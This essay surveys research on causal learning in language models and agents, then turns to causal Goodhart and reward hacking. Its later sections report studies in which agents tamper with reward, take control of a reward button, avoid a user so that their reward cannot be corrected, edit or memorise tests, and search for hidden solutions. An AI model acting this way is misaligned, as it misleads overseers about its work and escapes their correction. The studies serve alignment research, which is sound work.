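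Zečević and colleagues express this with a *meta* structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about another system. Suppose a country's wealth raises both its chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Data on chocolate and laureates alone would not show whether eating more chocolate wins prizes. But if the data also include the causal graph itself, chocolate ← wealth → laureates, you can read from it that eating more chocolate doesn't. They call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that observations of a system do not in general determine the effects of interventions on it. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They accept that proving this would be extremely difficult.

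Lampinen and colleagues reply that text also reports experiments, and that reading about an experiment does not turn its results into observational data. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that removing confounding requires expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. Text contains both, so the hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning about causes from text, though a language model is not guaranteed to learn them.

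Both sides can agree that what a model learns this way depends on its sources. A model trained only on medical writing from before 1989 would probably have recommended suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because doctors believed that doing so saved lives. To do better, it would have had to take into account that the recommendation was not based on a trial.

### Questions that cannot be answered from memory

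Researchers can separate recall from reasoning by testing models on unfamiliar causal claims. Zečević and colleagues told language models that one invented thing caused another, with names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked what followed. They also took a familiar chain, in which rising temperatures melt polar ice and raise sea levels, and replaced one link with "people walking faster".

GPT-3 answered none of the six questions with invented words correctly, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. GPT-4's only mistakes were on questions that included real events, where outside knowledge could interfere, and it made none when given worked examples of the reasoning. GPT-4 could not have learned what a Quab causes from its training text, so its answers are evidence against the strictest version of the parrot argument. But they show only that it could follow a chain of stated causes, which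 is much easier than discovering one.

Models also did poorly on larger sets of questions at about the same time. CLadder covers all three of Pearl's levels, while Corr2Cause gives models a pattern of correlations and tests whether they can identify which causal claims follow. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) summarises the original studies, from 2023 and 2024, as finding that accuracy fell on CLadder's formal questions and was near chance on Corr2Cause. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores provide little evidence about current ones. High scores can also be hard to interpret, because published questions can end up in training data. Zečević and colleagues suspected this had happened with some of their own questions when GPT-4 did well on them.

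Xun avoided the problem by training small networks from scratch on invented worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X increased Y, but a hidden shared cause made the two negatively correlated. Each network was given four records from a world and predicted Y for several values of X set from outside. Every training question was about an intervention, and the networks differed in the kind of records they received.

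| Records shown | Correct direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, since observations alone did not reveal the hidden cause. The second is more worrying, because those networks had the relevant evidence and often followed the correlation anyway. Showing them four interventions alongside the observations did not solve the problem. But when Xun deleted the observations, the average estimated effect went from slightly negative to 56% of its true size. So the networks could use interventional evidence, but the observations had overridden it. A version with 0.93 billion parameters had a similar weakness.

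These networks handled short lists of numbers, so the result does not show how often a large language model would make the same mistake. It does suggest that causal Goodhart can occur even in a system that has already seen the right experiment, because when a correlation and a trial disagree, the system may use the correlation to decide what to change.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Network | Information present | Information used | Supports new interventions |
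|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes, for predicting moves | Yes, for edited boards; weak on new tasks |
| Taxi, random walks | Yes | Yes | Partly; it can lose its place |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Weakly | Weakly | No; rare detours often defeat it |
| Orbits, coordinates as symbols | Positions only roughly | No sign of Newton's law on new tasks | Not tested |
| Orbits, two past positions | Yes, the force | Not tested | Not tested |
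| GPT-4 on invented causes | Not examined | Used causes stated in the question | Not tested |
| Xun's networks, mixed records | Yes, in the records shown | Often overridden by observations | Often the wrong direction |

Training on prediction can therefore produce causal structure that a network uses, particularly when the data contain varied or random actions. The claim that this structure supports new interventions is the least certain of the three, and it matters most for choosing what to act on. The best evidence for it comes from a board game with fixed rules and no hidden causes.

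## How well AI agents find causes by experiment

The networks in Xun's experiment received records that someone else had chosen. An agent that runs its own experiments can test a correlation before acting on it, but it must choose what to test and decide when it has learned enough. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models do this in simulated worlds whose causal graphs are hidden from the models.

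### Repairing a system with 15 experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gives an agent a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls, 26 measurable signals and 15 experiments. It can record 400 units as they are, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It sees a reported outcome but never the true objective. The names and units of measurement are realistic, but the researchers assign the controls' causal roles at random, so background knowledge is little help in finding which control matters.

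In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6, and the plants cannot take up a nutrient. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because a hidden variable, the planting cohort, affects all three. Correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

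The agent finally recommends a fix, and the experimenters simulate its effect on the true objective:

benefit = (objective with the fix − objective with no change) / (objective with the best fix − objective with no change)

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9, which in the greenhouse means a yield of about 1,005. The *fix rate* is the share of worlds where the fix passes. *Acceptance* also requires a mostly correct explanation of which signal marks the hidden cause, which correlates are misleading, and in which direction each lever works. The table gives averages over three runs on 54 worlds.

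| Model | Fix rate | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model had acceptance below 4%. Single runs are noisy. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

Each world contains one of nine causal structures, all designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing will fail. The next table shows fix rates for seven of them. Claude's figures come from 60 worlds per structure, and those for the GPT models from six worlds run three times.

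| Structure | What makes it hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trap | One control moves only the reported outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | 37% | 72% | 61% |
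| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The surrogate trap tests directly for causal Goodhart. It has the same structure as a drug that improves a blood test but not the patient. Suppose the objective and the reported outcome both start at 60 and could reach 90. The true lever raises both to 90, while the misleading control raises only the reported outcome to 90. The two controls look equally good when judged by the reported outcome, but recommending the misleading one has a benefit of 0.

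The agents did well here, though the fix rate may overstate how well they understood the problem. Benefit depends only on the objective, so an agent that sets both controls passes, as does one that recognizes which control is misleading. To tell the controls apart, an agent would have to check more than the reported outcome, such as whether leaf damage or another sign of the hidden cause also changed.

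### Using correlations to choose what to test

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a short script that involves no language model. It works as follows:

1. Record one batch and rank every control by its correlation with the reported outcome.
2. Test the top three, moving each one both up and down.
3. Search for the best dose of the most promising one or two.

The script fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds it fixed 52.8%, against 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for random settings. It has some advantages, since it keeps all its data in memory and never has to describe a control in words. But its results show that correlations can be useful even in worlds built to make them misleading. The script uses correlations only to shortlist controls, then runs an experiment to choose which one to change. Because it tests both directions,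 a correlation with the wrong sign does little damage. The script fixed no world with competing causes or a hidden subtype.

Choosing experiments is also a different skill from interpreting them. In a second set of tasks, the question specifies which effect to estimate or which decision to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered up to 90% of the main questions in that set, though it almost never repaired a system.

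### Recovering the whole graph

In the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, Deb and colleagues require an agent to submit the whole causal graph after a few interventions, although fixing a problem may require changing only one variable. They score the graph by F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the agent found.

| Method | Submitted arrows that were right | True arrows found | F1 |
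|---|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The classical algorithm finds which variables are independent given others and uses v-structures to orient as many links as it can. It then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected links and checks whether the variables linked to it change. It leaves many links undirected, while the language models assign directions more often and are wrong more often.

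Random guessing scores well because the graphs are dense. In the easiest worlds, which have four variables, arrows join five of the six pairs. An arrow drawn at random is right with probability 5/6 × 1/2, or 42%. GPT-5.4 therefore did no better than chance.

These results are only weak evidence about the best current models. Deb and colleagues tested only two models, both older than the leading ones in ACED, on eight worlds at each of six levels. The agents began with between 15 and 50 observations. At the two levels with only 15, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the classical algorithm. It also scored higher without interventions (36.1%) than with them, so its experiments apparently did not improve its graphs.

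Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, separate predicting an outcome from finding its causes. Their agent studies measurements of crystals, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations. It also states its current causal graph at every step. These are GPT-5.2's results with six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the graph |
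|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent can see every other property of the second crystal, so it needs only a formula that fits the numbers. That formula can be accurate even if many of the arrows are wrong.

Many failures came from stopping too soon. Successful and failed runs both left about half their interventions unused, and failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Having the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised accuracy on four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. Giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experiments instead raised its accuracy on worlds of that size from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse.

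### A theorem about why language models fail

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual ways of training and prompting cannot produce reliable causal discovery. Their theorem covers predictors that score an answer by its similarity to what they have learned. For two nearly identical candidates,

difference in score ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

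where δ measures how far the candidates are from being identical, and B and κ limit the sizes of the predictor's weights and representations. With Bκ = 1, the scores can differ by 0.2 when δ is 0.02, but only by 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that descriptions of different graphs overlap more as variables are added, so δ shrinks and the right answer becomes harder to separate from the wrong one.

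The theorem holds for such predictors, but it applies to a language model only in the "lazy" regime, where training changes the weights so little that the internal features stay fixed. Roy and Parbhoo assume this regime and do not show that large models learn this way. In their leading example, they also wrongly say that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ are not Markov equivalent. The two graphs are equivalent, like the two candidate graphs for the staff course, so correlations cannot distinguish them.

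Their remedy has a language model answer small questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, while a separate program updates the probability of each candidate graph. This raised the F1 score of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34.2 to 93.2 on the Corr2Cause test. But the model answers from the text it already has, without experiments or new evidence. The gain suggests that the model reasons better in small steps when a separate program tracks the probabilities. The results on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables are harder to interpret, because the correct answer to every question is "no", and always answering "no" would score 100%.

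### Which objects switch on the machine

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs only one of them or all of them to light up.

The second rule takes more work to discover. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and the learner tries each object alone. If either blicket alone lights the machine, two of the four tests light it, so the learner knows the rule and which objects are blickets. If both blickets are needed, the machine stays dark in all four tests. The learner can then rule out the "any one" rule, but the blickets could still be any of the 11 possible sets of two or more objects.

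Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 306 adults and six language models in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. The table shows how often those who chose their own tests got both the rule and the objects right. The figures cover 51 adults and 24 trials of each model per rule.

| | Any one will do | All needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
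| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and newer models would probably do better still. The other five models had much more trouble with the "all needed" rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment with the same pattern, which resembles a known bias in adults. Some of the gap reflects the extra tests the rule requires, but a preference for "any one will do" could also make an agent stop before trying combinations.

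People did better when they chose the tests themselves. Under the "all needed" rule, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who watched someone else's tests. A third group planned their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded.

An agent can also choose its own tests badly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic puzzle in which the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, but it would also fit "any rising numbers". Trying 1, 5, 20 would separate the two rules, because it fits only the second. All eleven models they evaluated favoured tests that agreed with their current guess, and the models that did so least tended to find the rule more often. Prompts that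 encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

The same advice helped with blickets, at least for models that reason before answering. Qwen3-32B's success rose from 57% to 86% when the prompt told it to try the opposite of its previous test, though most gains were smaller. When the same model answered without written reasoning, the prompt lowered its success. Most of the models tested were older open-weight ones.

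Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI changed the machine's rule partway through. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when they gave it a fixed sequence of stages for exploring, combining, evaluating and verifying. A separate monitor also helped. It checked for evidence that an established rule had stopped working, and then prompted the agent to investigate. But the designers had written "the rule has changed" into the monitor as a possibility, so the agent didn't have to think of it unaided.

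### Giving the agent a causal model

If agents are poor at finding the causal graph, someone could supply it. Song and Cai (2027) tested this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* on everyday agent tasks, including simulated customer service and household chores. Their system, Causal Compose, uses records of earlier actions to work out which parts of an environment affect which others. It checks each action's prerequisites and predicts its consequences beforehand, then compares the prediction with what happened.

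| Success rate | Retail service | Airline service | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| Model of typical sequences | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| True causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| Causal Compose | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

The true graph alone helped a good deal in the retail tasks and hardly at all in the household tasks, and it did worse than a model of typical sequences in the airline tasks. How the agent uses the graph evidently matters as much as whether the graph is right. In one comparison, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. These results have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai describe such results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

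Causal Compose can also include arrows that don't exist. In the theoretical analysis, it keeps an arrow after one successful check, and the theorem limits only the chance of missing a true arrow. The actions in its records were also not random, so an agent that usually issues a refund when a customer is already about to cancel could mistake the refund for the cause of the cancellation.

### Where investigations stop

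ACED shows in the most detail how far current agents get, because Chen and colleagues could grade every combination of controls that an agent tried. The table shows the share of worlds in which each model reached each stage on its first run.

| | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
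| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always find a true lever and learn which way to move it. But in almost half of the worlds they never run a fix that works, most often because they lack a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 fails more often at the first stage, finding a true lever and learning which way to move it. Once any agent has run a working fix, it recommends that fix 95% of the time.

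Some of the failures come from the test conditions. An agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's stayed the same. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test used only 54 worlds and results varied so much between runs.

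Worlds with two causes are harder because an agent can fix one cause without noticing the other, and a larger budget may not solve this. Suppose one cause accounts for 60% of the loss and the other for 40%. An agent that fixes the first sees a large, real improvement, but the result doesn't show that 40% of the loss remains. If the agent stops there, its benefit is 0.6 and the repair fails. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 identified exactly which subgroup to treat but left the second cause in place each time.

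## Whether a capable AI's levers move its designer's goal

An agent that finds every way to affect a system may still not use the ones that advance its designer's goal. It can avoid causal Goodhart with respect to its own objective, meaning that each action changes its reward as it predicted. But its designer chose that reward as a proxy for the goal, and the same action may leave the goal unchanged.

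Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he knew of no good AI example, but he seems to have been thinking of errors by the AI itself. He thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where causal Goodhart would be a problem, and that the others could easily avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that avoiding it requires the right counterfactuals, which means correctly predicting what would happen under each possible action. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has predicted the effect of that action incorrectly.

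Manheim was less confident, arguing in 2018 that working out causes is computationally hard and needs a lot of data, and that building AI will not change this. He expected the errors to appear mainly after deployment, because people who design tests usually choose the available actions with the causes already in mind. Telling an AI to limit its side effects would not help much, since it would predict those effects with the same faulty model. Later results suggest that "easily" was too strong, since the leading models failed in about a quarter of the worlds even in ACED's surrogate trap, where agents did comparatively well.

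Manheim also argued that an AI with better causal models than ours could still do harm. In his example, a person asks for a glass of water. The AI knows that water also has a heavy form, containing a different isotope of hydrogen, and serves equal amounts of both. One glass would do no harm, but someone who drank nothing else would eventually become seriously ill. The AI understands water better than the person does, but its choice could cause harm because the person didn't know there was anything more to specify.

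### Ten hours of an agent's time

Suppose an agent has ten hours. An hour of real work raises both the goal and the reward by 1. An hour spent polishing the report on that work raises the reward by 3 and has no effect on the goal.

| What the agent knows | Hours of work | Hours on the report | Reward | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that work pays | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both levers | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

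The agent that knows both levers made no causal error, since it expected a reward of 30 and got 30. But the designer may be misled. When agents know only about work, reward equals the goal however long they work, so the designer may take a reward of 30 to mean 30 units of the goal.

The agent's better causal knowledge has therefore made the designer worse off. If the agent had falsely believed that an hour spent on the report added only half a point, it would have worked for all ten hours. A very adaptable agent is unlikely to keep such a false belief. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps its reward near the maximum under enough interventions must know about everything that influences the reward, including the report.

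Demski and Garrabrant describe a more extreme version, in which programmers press a button to reward an AI and the AI takes control of the button. They suggest this might count as extremal Goodhart, or as causal Goodhart because the intervention breaks the correlation between button presses and the behaviour the programmers want. The causal label fits Garrabrant's original definition, since the AI raises the proxy by a mechanism that does not involve the goal.

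### The path that bypasses the goal

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that also marks which variable an agent decides and which it tries to maximise. For the ten hours, it has two paths:

split of hours → work done → reward
split of hours → report → reward

The work done is the designer's goal, and the lower path reaches the reward without passing through it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which is present when an agent's influence on a variable X matters to its reward. Imagine that the agent follows its best plan, except that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal plan, this changes the expected reward:

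E[M with X as under d | observations] ≠ E[M | observations]

Here M is the reward. In the example, the best plan is to spend all ten hours on the report, which gives a reward of 30. Let d be the decision to work for ten hours.

| Variable X | Its contribution to reward under the best plan | Its contribution under d | Reward if only X changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Work done | 0 | 10 | 40 |

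Both rewards differ from 30, so the agent has a control incentive on both the report and the work, although it does no work. It would gain from more work if the work took no time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams do not show the relative strength of different incentives, and the designer's loss here depends entirely on that relative strength.

The diagrams are better at ruling incentives out than at confirming them. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have a control incentive on X only if the graph contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. When such a path exists, some choice of numbers for the graph creates the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of this kind exists. Side effects need no such path, so an agent can damage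 something it has no incentive to control.

### Taking the bypass out of the objective

A designer could try to remove the incentive by changing what the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. In one version of its Rocks & Diamonds environment, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes by the user, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds, but the agent can also avoid the user or change the reward settings itself.

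*Current reward function optimisation* removes the benefit of changing the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded. The agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function, so the change by itself gains the agent nothing.

The result depends on how the agent plans for its own future behaviour. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would make it act differently later, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds. This second design can make the agent act inconsistently, since it may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then have to clear them out. The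 design also relies on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for instance, the agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping pictures of diamonds over the agent's camera lens. They propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which the pictures would not change. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

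Neither remedy helps if the reward function gives too much reward for a polished report. The agent has not tampered with anything, and its current reward function still assigns ten hours of polishing a reward of 30. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not settle how to specify a good reward.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes crediting an agent only with the effects of its actions along approved paths. Effects along other paths are calculated as if the agent had taken some default action. In the paper's example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and a short cut gives 10, but a person is blocking the short cut, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific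 objective evaluates each route as if the person were still in the way, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short cut, because it responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

In the ten-hour example, the default could be a plain report that takes no extra time. An hour of polishing then adds nothing to the objective, and the agent works for all ten hours. But if the designer learns about the work only from the report, ignoring the report would also remove the reward for working. The objective must count the work's effect on the report but not the polishing's, so someone has to estimate what an unpolished report on the same work would have contained.

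This requires a causal graph, which is hard to draw for most real settings. Experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step, although a designer with a good simulator can calculate them. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless. They simulated a recommender system that could make users' tastes more predictable through what it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the change in tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

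### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding agents with automated tests. Working software is the goal, and the share of tests passed is the proxy. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models pass tests without meeting the goal by making the two incompatible. They altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so that any pass meant the model had cheated, for example by editing the tests. These are the results for GPT-5:

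| Tasks | Conditions | Passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 92% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Larger projects, one altered test | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Larger projects, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Larger projects, contradictory tests | Strict, with an option to flag the task for a person | 9% |

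More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models are now well behind the best ones. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without that prompt and 37.5% with it.

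On solvable tasks, cheating is hard to tell from ordinary bugs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in project size.

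Zhao and colleagues' term for this whole gap, reward hacking, is too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly cheating. But a programmer who honestly builds each feature and fails to connect them would also produce a gap. The benchmark measures how far the proxy overstates success at the goal, whatever the reason.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined agents' behavior rather than their scores. He gave nine models 20 hard problems from large software projects, in an isolated environment with the published solutions removed. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made one search that Gui considers ordinary engineering. The comparison included no GPT models.

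Training seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks by a relative 301% in coding environments and 43% in others. A model that had exploited 5% of coding tasks would exploit about 20% after such an increase. The increase may be larger in coding because much of this training uses coding tasks, where exploits may have been rewarded.

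### Whether a known lever gets pulled

The ten-hour example assumes that the agent pursues reward, and trained systems may not. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, but it need not produce a system that represents its reward and plans to increase it. GPT-5's results support this doubt. With looser instructions, it passed 92% of the contradictory short problems, which could be passed only by cheating, so it was evidently able to cheat. Stricter wording reduced the rate to 1%, whereas a system that aimed only to pass would have kept cheating.

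Gui attributes the searches to a "learned shortcut", a habit from training environments in which the answers had been easy to find. In at least one run, though, the behaviour looked more deliberate, because the model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the answer might therefore be nearby. If training rewarded polishing reports more than working, the trained agent will polish reports, whether from habit or by calculation. The difference matters when conditions change, because a habit may persist after it stops being useful, while an agent that plans may find levers that never appeared in training.

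Real work may also be the most efficient way for an agent to raise its reward. Suppose a more capable agent produces 4 units of the goal in an hour of work, while an hour on the report still adds 3 to the reward. It will work for all ten hours, and the goal will reach 40. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, which fits this account. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models tended to cheat more, which also fits, because honest work could never pass the tests and greater ability could only make cheating easier.

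This protection is weakest at the limit of an agent's ability, where honest work becomes difficult. The larger gaps on big projects and the searches after stalled attempts fit this pattern. Since people tend to give better models harder tasks, models will probably keep working near that limit as they improve. Designers can also make the bypass harder. Hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to almost nothing, though it also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Punishing visible signs of cheating is riskier. In the training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer.

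Causal skill is not harmful in itself. Suppose the agent could spend two hours building a tool that doubles the value of each later hour of work. An agent aimed at the goal would use its causal knowledge to find this lever and reach 16 instead of 10, while one aimed at the reward would ignore the tool because 16 is less than 30. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Goodhart problems would not arise for a system that directly optimised what we want. Designers use proxies because they do not know how to specify what they want.

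One proposal is to have the agent treat its reward as evidence about the goal. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning* in their work on tampering. In the ten-hour example, the agent's knowledge of how polishing affects the score led to a reward of 30 and a goal of 0. With direct learning, the agent would use that knowledge to recognize that a polished score is poor evidence of work, so it would have no reason to polish.

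With this method, the difficulty becomes giving the agent correct assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. The designer has to supply these assumptions, because the agent never observes the goal and so cannot learn them from its data. If they are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even if they are correct, the agent has an incentive to obtain more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.
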